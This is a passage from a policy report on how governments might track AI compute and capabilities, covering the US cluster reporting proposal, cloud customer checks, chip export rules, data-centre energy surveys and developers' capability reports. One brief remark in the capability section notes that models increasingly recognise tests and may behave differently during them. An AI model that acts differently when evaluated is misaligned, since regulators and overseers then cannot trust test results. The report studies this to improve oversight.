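The cluster threshold was high relative to the training threshold. A cluster of 50,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of its 16-bit peak completes 10^26 operations in about 58 days. If the cluster threshold is read as referring to 16-bit operations, this cluster falls below it, so BIS would have learned of the developer only from its training run. The cluster threshold would have added the most information about companies that held a great deal of compute but used it for something other than one very large run, such as serving customers or training many smaller models.

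Another problem is that the networking test is a poor measure of how much compute a company controls, though it makes sense if the aim is to find machines that can work closely on one training run. It covers machines that are "transitively connected", so two machines belong to the same cluster if a chain of fast links joins them, even without a direct link. Suppose a company has 60,000 H100s in each of two halls. If a fast link joins the halls, the company has one cluster of 1.19 × 10^20 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which it must report. If the link is slower, it has two clusters of 5.9 × 10^19 and has to report neither.

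### What became of the rule

Comments on the proposal closed on 11 October 2024. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as unfinished that November in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. The executive order behind the proposal was revoked in January 2025, which The White House confirmed to Congress in *House Document 119-28* (2025). Neither a final rule nor a formal notice of withdrawal appears to have followed.

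The revocation ended the instruction to collect the data but did not change the Defense Production Act. A later president could therefore order a similar survey if the act's information-gathering powers were in force at the time. BIS issued the pilot survey less than three months after President Biden signed the original order, which suggests that a new one could also come quickly.

### What cloud providers know

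Many developers rent their hardware, so cloud companies hold much of the information that a register would need. In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* proposed duties for American providers of "infrastructure as a service", which rent out raw computing power. The providers and their foreign resellers would have had to run customer identification programmes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*. Providers would also have had to report when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model that could help with malicious hacking.

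Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024) explains that the proposal carried out both a January 2021 executive order on foreign hackers and part of the 2023 order on AI. The first was the basis for identifying customers, and the second for reporting training runs. The revocation in January 2025 removed only the 2023 order, so it weakened the case for identifying customers less than the case for reporting training runs. Neither requirement had become law by March 2025, the date of the copy used for AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. Even in force, the rule would have covered only foreign customers. It would not have covered an American developer renting from an American cloud, which is a common arrangement among the companies that state laws now regulate.

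Proposals for "know your customer" checks on compute borrow from banking rules, which require banks to verify their customers' identities and report suspicious payments to the authorities. Under these proposals, cloud providers would verify the identity of anyone who rents more than a set amount of compute, keep records, and report the largest or most worrying cases to the government. The approach is attractive because providers have less reason than developers to understate compute use and need accurate figures for billing.

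A provider's records show how many chips a customer rented, what type they were, how they were networked, how long the customer used them and who paid. Power use and network traffic may offer clues about whether the customer was training a model or running one. Without looking at the customer's data, which contracts and encryption often prevent, a provider generally cannot tell what the model was, what data went into it or what it can do.

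The records give an upper limit on training compute. In the earlier example, 20,000 H100s ran at half speed for 84 days and performed 7.2 × 10^25 operations. A provider that knew only the number of chips and days would calculate a ceiling of 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic. It could report only that the customer might have crossed the American threshold, which would give an official good reason to ask the customer for its own count.

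If the customer had rented half the chips from each of two providers, each would have calculated a ceiling of 7.2 × 10^25 and had no reason to report. Banks have the same problem when a customer splits a large deposit among branches. Someone has to combine the reports to see the total, so checks by individual providers work much better if they feed a central register.

### Chips sold abroad

Federal rules now require more reporting on AI chips that leave the United States than on those that stay. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips to China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming refusal. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), an exporter must state how many units of the chip it has shipped within the United States and certify that its total shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half the number it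 ships to American customers. It must also describe how the buyer will vet customers and secure the hardware, and list remote users who are located, or whose parent companies are located, in China, Russia, Iran or five other places.

An independent American laboratory has to confirm the chips' performance before they leave, so the technical figures do not depend on the exporter. But the laboratory cannot check who will later log in to the machines. The licences may also yield few reports from now on, because Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

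Further up the supply chain, a rule of 16 January 2025 created reporting requirements and a customer-vetting form for advanced chips, and tightened the conditions for the factories that make and package them. The rule was still in force in mid-2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

Broader schemes have not lasted. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued a day earlier, would have set licensing terms for chip exports worldwide, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and stopped enforcing it. A later draft rule would have required American approval for AI chip exports to any country, but the Commerce Department withdrew it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Either rule would probably have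 given the department a record of most large foreign purchases as a by-product of licensing.

A Chinese company can also use Nvidia chips without importing any, by renting them in Malaysia. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* argued in 2025 that no American export control would restrict renting out cloud computing once the Diffusion Rule was gone. To close this gap, the department said on 17 November 2026 that it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to Southeast Asian countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. According to eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations*, the new rules require a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that serves customers in barred countries. An operator would then have to know its customers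 and tell the exporter about them.

Nvidia has begun to build a private register. On 30 November it announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, according to Qazinform's *Nvidia tightens global oversight of AI chips amid security concerns*. The system covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips so far. That is roughly the number of H100s in a single cluster at the 2024 proposal's threshold, so coverage is still thin. Nvidia also inspects sites after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed penalties for customers who fail to comply.

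Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced chips and notify the government if they suspect that some have reached prohibited users. Eastland reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it has not yet held this year's final vote. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department authority over the renting of chips abroad.

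How much the Chip Security Act would reveal depends on how chips are tracked. An earlier version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), permitted regular on-site audits, certificates from an American company in control of the chips, or a "ping" test, in which a server at a known location measures how quickly a chip responds. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick response proves that the chip is near. Audits and ping tests provide evidence from outside the company, while a certificate relies on the company's own report. All three methods concern a chip's location and don't reveal what its user is computing.

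### What a register would miss

Hardware abroad is the largest gap in any national register. The 2024 proposal covered the foreign branches of American companies, but on a plain reading it did not require subsidiaries formed under foreign law to file, because they are separate entities. It also did not cover foreign companies with clusters in their own countries. Export records fill part of this gap, but only for chips that American law controls. A data centre in China full of Huawei chips would appear in neither the register nor the export records.

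The register can be accurate but unhelpful when hardware is rented. The company that buys a cluster files the report, and if that company is a cloud provider, the entry contains no information about the customers who use the machines. It is also unclear whether a developer that rents an entire cluster for two years has come into "possession" of it. If so, officials would need to recognise that two reports cover the same hardware to avoid counting it twice. If not, the developer would have appeared in the records only for a training run above 10^26 operations. Separate fields for the owner, the operator and the main tenant would resolve both cases.

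A register would omit clusters below the reporting threshold, however many of them one company had. A company with ten separate clusters of 50,000 H100s would hold 500,000 chips, yet none of the clusters would be reportable if performance were measured at 16-bit precision. Companies spread hardware over many sites for ordinary reasons, such as the supply of electricity, so a register could miss some of the largest holders even if none of them meant to avoid it. Deliberate avoidance would widen the gap. Rahman finds that developers could train models above every existing compute threshold on dispersed hardware that stays below every proposed reporting threshold for clusters, though the cost makes this unattractive today.

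One remedy is to lower the threshold. An agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025 would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, about 1/6,300 of the American threshold. Rahman would add a memory threshold of 1,280 gigabytes, the total for those 16 chips, because a definition based on speed alone overlooks slower hardware that can hold a large model. Rahman considers the burden low, since ordinary research workstations and single servers fall under both limits. But Scher and colleagues designed their threshold to enforce a ban on large training runs. As a reporting rule, it would cover many universities and small firms whose filings nobody would have time to read, so a threshold of about a thousand chips might be a better compromise.

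Counting chips by owner would address the case of the ten clusters more directly. A company would report all the advanced chips that it and its affiliates hold once the group's total reached a threshold, regardless of the speed of the links between halls. Officials would lose some information about which machines can work together on one training run, unless the form also asked for a breakdown by site.

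A register could also track chips from the point of sale. Rahman favours one in which holders report possession, transfer and decommissioning, and notes that dispersed training is inefficient and so needs more chips in total, which makes it harder to hide from a register that covers most of the supply. If sellers and buyers both reported, a sale omitted by one would still appear in the other's reports. Rahman rates such a register, combined with location checks, as highly effective against private companies and moderately effective against states, and would back it with short-notice inspections and audits of suspicious purchases. It would work best for new chips, because much of the hardware already in use cannot support location checks. Owners can combine this older hardware with newer machines, so it would remain a gap in the system until it wears out.

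## Energy surveys of data centres

Electricity data are the closest thing governments have to a working compute register. AI hardware needs power, which utilities meter for billing. Governments also want the figures for reasons that have little to do with AI safety, such as grid planning, so they can keep collecting them even if an AI law is repealed. The American cluster register never took effect, but large data centres in the EU have had to report their energy use annually since 2024, and the US government plans to start an annual survey in 2027.

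### From megawatts to chips

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server adds to this. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) cites a test in which a system with eight advanced chips drew a median of 7.92 kilowatts while training a model, or about 0.99 kilowatts per chip. Cooling and other equipment in the building use more power. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy a data centre uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of about 1.4 brings the total to about 1.4 kilowatts per chip.

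On that assumption, one megawatt runs about 700 H100s. The 101,000 H100s that would have met the 2024 cluster test in 16-bit arithmetic need about 140 megawatts. A megawatt would run about 880 chips in a very efficient building with a PUE of 1.15, but about 530 in an inefficient one with a PUE of 1.9. The conversion is therefore accurate enough to tell a small cluster from a huge one, but not to decide whether a cluster is just above a threshold. It also changes with each generation of chips.

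Energy surveys often set their thresholds by the power capacity of the computing equipment, excluding cooling. One megawatt of this capacity is enough for about 1,000 H100s.

| Scheme | Threshold | Rough equivalent in H100s | Who files | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU energy database | 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | 500 | Data-centre operators | Yearly since 2024 |
| US Form EIA-872 | 1 megawatt of computing equipment | 1,000 | Data-centre operators | Proposed |
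| Large-load registry of the PJM grid | 50 megawatts | 36,000 | Utilities | Approved |
| 2024 cluster test | 10^20 operations per second (about 140 megawatts) | 101,000 | Owners of clusters | Never took effect |

All three energy thresholds are well below the cluster test. A cluster of 50,000 H100s would draw about 70 megawatts and exceed all three, but the 2024 proposal could have missed it.

### The American surveys

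Estimates of how much electricity American data centres use come from models. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, calculate consumption from equipment shipments and the power each type of device needs. For 2023, an earlier estimate from the same laboratory, Lawrence Berkeley, was 176 terawatt-hours, while the International Energy Agency's model gave 154, according to Rigzone's *EIA Launches Pilot Studies to Assess Data Center Energy Demand*. The gap of 22 terawatt-hours equals a constant load of 2.5 gigawatts, enough to run about 1.8 million H100s, though different definitions may explain part of it.

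The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, first tried to survey data centres directly in its 2018 survey of commercial buildings. It approached 50 sites and got nine usable responses. According to the Congressional Research Service, the others did not reply, sent incomplete answers or turned out not to be data centres. EIA's *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021) gives a response rate of 26 per cent, which is higher than nine out of 50, probably because the agency left out buildings that did not qualify. EIA concluded that it would need a good list of data centres and the industry's cooperation. A compute register would need both too.

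For the same 2018 survey, EIA asked energy suppliers how much they had sold to the buildings in its sample. The law required suppliers to answer, and EIA reports that more than 90 per cent did, for both electricity and natural gas. The legal duty may not fully explain this response rate, because suppliers also have billing records to hand and are reporting their customers' consumption rather than their own.

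After a lawsuit stopped its 2024 survey of cryptocurrency miners, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) went back to voluntary pilots. It launched three on 25 March 2026, using web questionnaires in Texas and Washington state and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). It had identified 196 companies with data centres in these areas and asked each to report on at least one site. A company with 20 sites could answer for only one, so the pilots would not have produced a total for any region even if every company had responded. Senator Warren's office (2026) complained that the pilots were voluntary and covered only a fraction of the country's data centres.

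A letter that EIA sent to Senator Elizabeth Warren on 9 April lists the survey topics, which include annual electricity use, on-site power generation, "server metrics", and the data centre's type, age, floor area, PUE and cooling. The server questions are the closest to a compute register's, but the letter does not specify whether they distinguish AI chips from ordinary processors. To limit the burden, the agency gave each location only some of the questions. It wanted answers by May, planned a second round with a refined questionnaire in at least three more states, and expected to finish both rounds by 30 September. A mandatory national survey would follow.

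The most useful results for anyone designing a compute register would be how many of the 196 companies answered and which questions they left blank, but neither seems to be public. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) found no published results from the pilots at the end of November, so it is not yet possible to tell whether companies have become more cooperative since 2018.

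The agency nevertheless proposed the national survey, Form EIA-872, on 27 November. It would collect data every year from data centres designed for at least one megawatt of computing equipment. EIA expects 1,400 responses that take 12,200 hours in total, or nearly nine hours each. The 2024 cluster rule might have required roughly 330 hours per company. The survey's definition of a data centre includes campuses whose buildings share power and cooling, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. This should make it harder for an operator to stay below the threshold by counting each building separately.

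Voltgrid News points out that the notice does not list the questions or specify whether companies must answer. EIA promised a mandatory survey in its April letter, and a 1974 law allows fines for businesses that withhold energy information the government has demanded. In early 2024 the maximum fine was $12,937 per violation, a small sum for the owner of a large data centre.

Comments are open until 26 January 2027. The White House budget office must then approve the form after a further comment period of at least 30 days, so approval is unlikely before late February. Each survey would ask about the previous year, so a cluster switched on in January 2027 would first appear in data collected in 2028. Under the 2024 cluster proposal, the government would often have learned of such a cluster before it was built.

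EIA would publish only aggregate figures, under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018. The act allows data given under a promise of confidentiality to be used only for statistical purposes, unless the company consents to another use. This strong restriction should make operators more willing to answer fully, but officials who enforce AI rules would get national statistics and no data on individual sites.

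### The European database

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires reporting from data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, except those that serve only defence and civil protection. Operators must file by 15 May each year, generally for the previous calendar year, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026). They report each site's name, location and owner or operator, along with 24 indicators that CMS's *Specification of the European publication obligations for data centres* sorts into energy and sustainability, computing equipment, and data traffic. As written, these requirements cover much of the information a compute register would include.

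About 770 data centres, roughly 36 per cent of those eligible, reported in the first round, in 2024, according to IIR's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. Some member states sent nothing. Other filings were plainly wrong. Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* describes cases in which the computing equipment supposedly used more energy than the entire site. Some omissions were lawful, because operators could leave out first-year figures that they had no systems to collect, according to the Uptime Institute, an industry research firm.

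The Uptime Institute (2025) found that 27 per cent of the Dutch sites that reported, with 48 per cent of the floor space, left out both their total energy use and that of their computing equipment. On average, these sites were about two and a half times as large as the sites that gave the figures. A compute register with the same pattern of omissions would be missing data on larger sites, which matter most.

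It is hard to tell whether participation has improved, because as of spring 2026 the European Commission's page on the scheme still listed an analysis for the 2024 round only.

Some gaps will persist even if every operator tries to comply. In a colocation data centre, the operator provides the building, power and cooling, while customers install their own servers. The operator neither owns nor has access to these servers, according to *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from EUDCA, the industry's European association. The rules therefore exempt colocation operators from some questions about computing capacity. These operators can usually still report the site's electricity use, so power data are likely to be more complete than any chip count that relies on the same operators.

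The Commission first responded with guidance, including a manual and a reporter's guide in September 2025. On 21 September 2026, it published the *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), which gives Parliament and the member states two months to object. The database will automatically produce a label grading the energy and water efficiency of each data centre that has filed. The first labels are due by 15 August 2027, and national authorities will have time to check filings before then, according to InfoCom, a Greek technology outlet. A data centre that does not file will have no label, which puts pressure on it only if customers care about labels. The Commission also plans to propose minimum performance standards in the second quarter of 2027, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data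 centres* (2026).

Outsiders will learn little about compute from the labels. PUE is a ratio, so a one-megawatt data centre and a 500-megawatt one can earn the same grade. The scheme keeps everything that is not on the label confidential, including a site's total electricity use.

### Registers of large loads

Grid stability is another reason American grid regulators are collecting data on large data centres. On 4 May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, issued its rarest level of alert over the way data centres draw power (Maksimov, *Information Is Power*, 2026). The Energy Department had already directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to develop rules for connecting large loads (Orrick, *FERC Grapples With Surging Reliability and Interconnection Demands From Data Centers*, 2025).

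商傳媒 reports that that commission has approved a plan requiring utilities in PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States, to report to a large-load registry any customer that uses 50 megawatts or more. NERC has also proposed reliability standards for computing loads of at least 50 megawatts that connect at 100 kilovolts or above.

Collecting reports from utilities avoids some of the problems of surveying data centres. A utility has less reason than its customer to hide a large load, and it often learns of a project before the chips arrive, because the customer must request a connection. But the registry's 50-megawatt threshold is high for tracking AI training. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that training one large model drew 25.3 megawatts, so a site built for that run alone would not appear in the registry.

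商傳媒 reports that Congress passed a bill on 1 December requiring EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, its annual survey of utilities. Because suppliers responded well in 2018, this could produce more complete figures than Form EIA-872.

Utilities do not meter the power that a data centre generates for itself. Institute for Energy Research's *Despite Hype, the Top 10 Data Center States Averaged 14.46¢ Per Kwh* cites a count of at least 46 data centres that generate their own power, with a combined capacity of 56 gigawatts. Most of that capacity is probably not running yet, since all American data centres together drew an average of only about 21 gigawatts in 2024, by the International Energy Agency's figures. The projects include some of the largest AI sites, such as one in Abilene, Texas, that Crusoe is building for OpenAI. Its demand is 1.2 gigawatts, enough for about 860,000 H100s. EIA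 asked about on-site generation in its pilot surveys, and gas suppliers' records could help fill the gap because many of these data centres burn gas.

### What a meter cannot show

A meter reading does not show whether a data centre is running AI. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2024 estimate by the Electric Power Research Institute that AI accounted for 10 to 20 per cent of data centres' energy use. Applied to the International Energy Agency's total for that year, this share would power 1.5 to 3 million H100s all year. The range comes from uncertainty about AI's share, so even a perfect measurement of total consumption would not narrow it.

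An annual energy total also cannot distinguish training a model from running it for users. In the earlier example, 20,000 H100s trained a model for 84 days. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they would draw 28 megawatts and consume about 56 gigawatt-hours. About 4,600 H100s answering users' questions all year would consume the same amount. Hourly readings could help distinguish these cases, because a long training run keeps chips near full load day and night, while demand from users tends to rise and fall. But the European filings cover a whole year, and EIA's pilots asked for annual consumption.

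Electricity use also does not identify the developer when the hardware is rented, and a compute register has the same gap. EIA did not list tenants' names among the topics for its pilots. Operators could supply their direct tenants' names from their leases, but under the confidentiality terms proposed for Form EIA-872, an AI regulator could not see those names without the companies' consent.

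## Capability reports: what developers must say their models can do

A capability report is a developer's account, with test results, of what its model can do, written for an authority or the public. Officials can estimate how much computing power went into a model from chip counts and electricity bills, but someone has to test the model to learn whether it can help a person make a weapon or break into a bank. The developer usually does this testing first.

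### What each regime asks for

The notification that EU providers send when a model crosses the compute threshold contains little about capability, unless they add benchmark results to contest the model's status. Most of the information about capability is in a later document, the Safety and Security Model Report, which the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes. Companies that sign the Code agree to give the AI Office this report by the time they put a model on the market. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that providers may show compliance with the AI Act in other ways, so a company that has not signed need not file a report in this form.

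In the Model Report, the company must justify its decision that the model's risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must include all test results relevant to those risks, and explain how it ran and scored each test and how hard it tried to bring out the model's abilities. It must also outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

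For each relevant test, the company supplies at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. This requirement takes little effort to meet and is useful because an official cannot tell from a score of zero alone whether the model lacked the ability, refused the task or was cut off by a software fault. A few transcripts will often show which.

A company that sends an interim report without delay may file up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith. The company must update the report when something seriously undermines its justification, such as further training, new tools or more computing power used for each answer. For its most capable models, it must also file an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

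The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. Companies publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the public may see nothing. When they do publish one, they may leave out commercial secrets and details that would weaken their safeguards.

American state law makes more information public but requires much less detail. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to add four summaries to the basic report on each new model: their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps taken under their safety frameworks. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain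 kinds. The report is due before or at release, and a system card (the technical document that many companies already publish with a model) can serve as the report.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same list. Neither act requires a company to name a test, give a score or describe the test conditions. A sentence saying that the model did not reach the company's threshold for biological risk might be enough.

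The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that California's law lets a company choose the standards and methods in its safety framework but then requires the company to follow them. California and New York both forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California lawmakers narrowed their state's ban to exempt reasonable statements made in good faith, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly's committee analysis. New York's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

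The federal rule proposed in 2024 would have collected the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. The results would have covered four dangers: helping non-state actors obtain biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication (Federal Register, 2024). Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements* notes that companies would also have had to describe what they had done to improve the results. But the proposal asked for the results of tests a company had conducted, so a company that had run no tests would apparently have had no results to report.

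| Report | Recipient | Due | Content on capabilities | What the developer may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification | European Commission | Within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold | Benchmark results, if the provider contests its status | Capability results, if it does not contest |
| EU Model Report (signatories of the Code) | AI Office | By market release | All relevant test results, methods, samples | Only what national security law requires |
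| EU public summary | Public | No fixed date; only where necessary | High-level results and safeguards | Commercial secrets; details that would weaken safeguards |
| California and New York transparency report | Public | By release | Summaries of risk assessments and results (large developers) | Trade secrets and security matters, with an explanation |
| California and New York summary on internal use | State office, in confidence | Every three months or on another schedule | Summary of risk assessments | Anything below the level of a summary |
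| 2024 US proposal | Commerce Department, in confidence | Within 30 days of its questions | Red-team results on four dangers | Tests the company had not run |

### Why the same model gets different scores

A test score depends on both the model and the effort testers put into drawing out its abilities, which they call elicitation. Elicitation includes the wording of the instructions, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts it gets and how long it may work on each. It also includes the scaffold, the software that lets a model plan, run code and correct its mistakes. A high score proves that the model has an ability, but a model with a low score may still have an ability that more elicitation would reveal.

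*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) studied the effect of giving models more text to work with and repeated chances to submit an answer. It used one simple scaffold and treats its results as a conservative lower bound on what more computing power can achieve. It notes that custom scaffolds and greater effort can substantially change a model's measured ability on the same test. The effect of extra computing power also varies by subject. It helped only weakly on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, perhaps because it cannot supply medical facts that a model lacks, though the automated grading may also be responsible. A regulator therefore cannot correct for low effort by adding a fixed percentage to every score.

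The following example is illustrative. Suppose a developer's framework treats a model as dangerous if it solves at least half of 100 hacking tasks. On 30 of the tasks the model succeeds in 80 per cent of attempts, on another 40 it succeeds in 15 per cent, and it never solves the remaining 30. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success in one attempt. The expected number of tasks solved is then:

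S(k) = 30 × (1 − 0.2^k) + 40 × (1 − 0.85^k)

| Attempts per task | Expected tasks solved | Cost at $5 per attempt | Result under the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | $500 | Below the line |
| 4 | 49 | $2,000 | Below the line |
| 5 | 52 | $2,500 | Above the line |
| 10 | 62 | $5,000 | Above the line |

The model is the same in every row, and a developer could truthfully report any of these scores. Which one matters depends on the threat. The last row applies to an intruder who can try ten times unnoticed and can tell when an attempt has worked, while the first applies if a single failure would expose the intruder. Real attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, so repetition would probably help less than the formula implies. But a determined attacker could also raise the odds by building a better scaffold or retraining the model.

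Chance also adds uncertainty near the threshold. With 100 tasks and a score around 50, the standard error is about five points, so a score of 49 is hardly different from one of 52. The Code calls for a safety margin to account for weak elicitation and other factors, but does not specify how large it should be.

Safeguards can also hide an ability. If a model refuses to write an exploit, a simple test records a failure, even though the model may be able to write it for someone who gets around the safeguard. For this reason, the *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, urged Google DeepMind to publish results for models without safety guardrails. Models also increasingly recognise tests, and may behave differently during them than in ordinary use.

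The Code's appendix on testing, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, addresses much of this. Companies must elicit a model's capabilities as well as relevant attackers could, and match the tools and scaffolds that ordinary users are likely to have. Their testers should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can find bugs and refusals that lower the score. The appendix suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. That is a long time for a company racing to release before a competitor, so weak elicitation does not necessarily indicate bad faith.

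### How reports mislead

A company has the most freedom when it picks the test and the version of the model to enter. In April 2025, Meta advertised a high ranking for its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. The ranking came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, which people could not download. Meta said that it experiments with many custom variants, and it had labelled this one as experimental. Meta wanted a high score, but a company reporting on weapons-related abilities would usually prefer a low one, and could use the same freedom to get it.

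Testing an earlier version of a model may also reveal little about the released one. In Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the American and British AI safety institutes and the independent laboratories METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers of its models. Testers of its o3 model worked with early versions. When former staff criticised such testing in the *Financial Times* in April 2025, OpenAI replied that the near-final versions it tests are essentially identical to the ones it releases. This may well be true, but outsiders can confirm it only by running the same tests on both. The Code's Model Report helps because it must describe the versions and compare their scores.

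Vague thresholds are harder to deal with because the company that wrote them also interprets them. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and treated it as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had broken California's law by not putting in place the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its own framework required for such a model.

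OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods, and it had judged from indirect tests and expert opinion that this model could not. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. OpenAI's reading is possible, but it shows the weakness of a law that enforces whatever a company has written. Lawyers will have good reason to prefer vague promises, because precise ones are easier to break.

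A company can also rewrite its framework. California requires the company to publish and justify any material change within 30 days, but the change does not need the state's approval. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) calls on Anthropic to reverse a change it made in version 3.0 of its framework, but Anthropic is free to keep the change.

When a developer publishes its report late, people can use the model before they can read about its risks. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, a document much like a system card, about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had tested the model's safety beforehand. California now requires the report by the time of release, but the act does not count access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model as a release. A company might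 claim this exception for an "experimental" release, though the claim would look weak if the general public were using the model for everyday work.

Developers release some models without a report. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. The state acts' compute threshold partly determines which models need a report. But the acts also require one for any "substantially modified" version of an existing frontier model, and they let each large developer explain in its framework how it decides which modifications count.

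Unreleased models are the largest omission from public reports. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. It published no system card for the model and said it did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. Neither state would require a public report in such a case today, because the duty begins when a company makes a model available to others. California's bill originally required companies to publish their risk assessments for internal models, but lawmakers changed this to a confidential summary for the state. The European Model Report is also due only on market release, although its six-month outlook should give the AI Office some warning of what is coming.

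### How complete are the published reports?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *CA AI Working Group Draft Report Comments* (2025). It fell to about 40 in late 2025, but the researchers had revised the indicators by then, so the fall does not reflect changes in developers' behaviour alone.

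Companies ran many tests on their flagship models but published too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model that has seen the answers in training may score well without having the ability being tested, so reports that omit this information can overstate what a model can do.

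*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines what companies promise to do. It gives each framework a percentage score on many criteria and combines the scores into weighted totals. One criterion is whether the company justifies its claim that its elicitation is strong enough to match that of potential attackers. A framework that listed fine-tuning, teams of cooperating models and other techniques got 75 per cent, but the reviewers wanted to know what resources the company assumed attackers would have and how much compute it would use for fine-tuning. The framework got 50 per cent in the wider category, which covers monitoring signs of risk. These scores measure the quality of a plan, so a company could score well without carrying it out.

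Outside researchers have trouble describing their own tests too. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audits academic papers that evaluate AI models, using eight items:

- reasoning mode
- thinking effort
- use of tools
- scaffolding
- use of several cooperating models
- prompting strategy
- method of access
- temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are

For the first six items, the audit records only whether a paper describes them. A paper that describes a badly written prompt gets the same credit as one that describes an excellent prompt. *Frontier Lag* acknowledges that the audit therefore misses part of the problem. A regulator who graded capability reports with a checklist would miss it too.

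*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sets excerpts from companies' public documents beside each safety and security measure in the third draft of the Code. This makes it easier to judge whether the Code would codify existing practice or require something new. The Future of Life Institute reported that by mid-2026, as legal deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks, but it also found that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear rules about who makes the decisions. Companies seem to have responded to the laws by lengthening their documents faster than they strengthened their commitments.

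### Three gaps between disclosure and its purpose

Even a complete report may not achieve what lawmakers wanted. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three common failures in laws that make developers describe their training data. Most of its argument also applies to capability reports.

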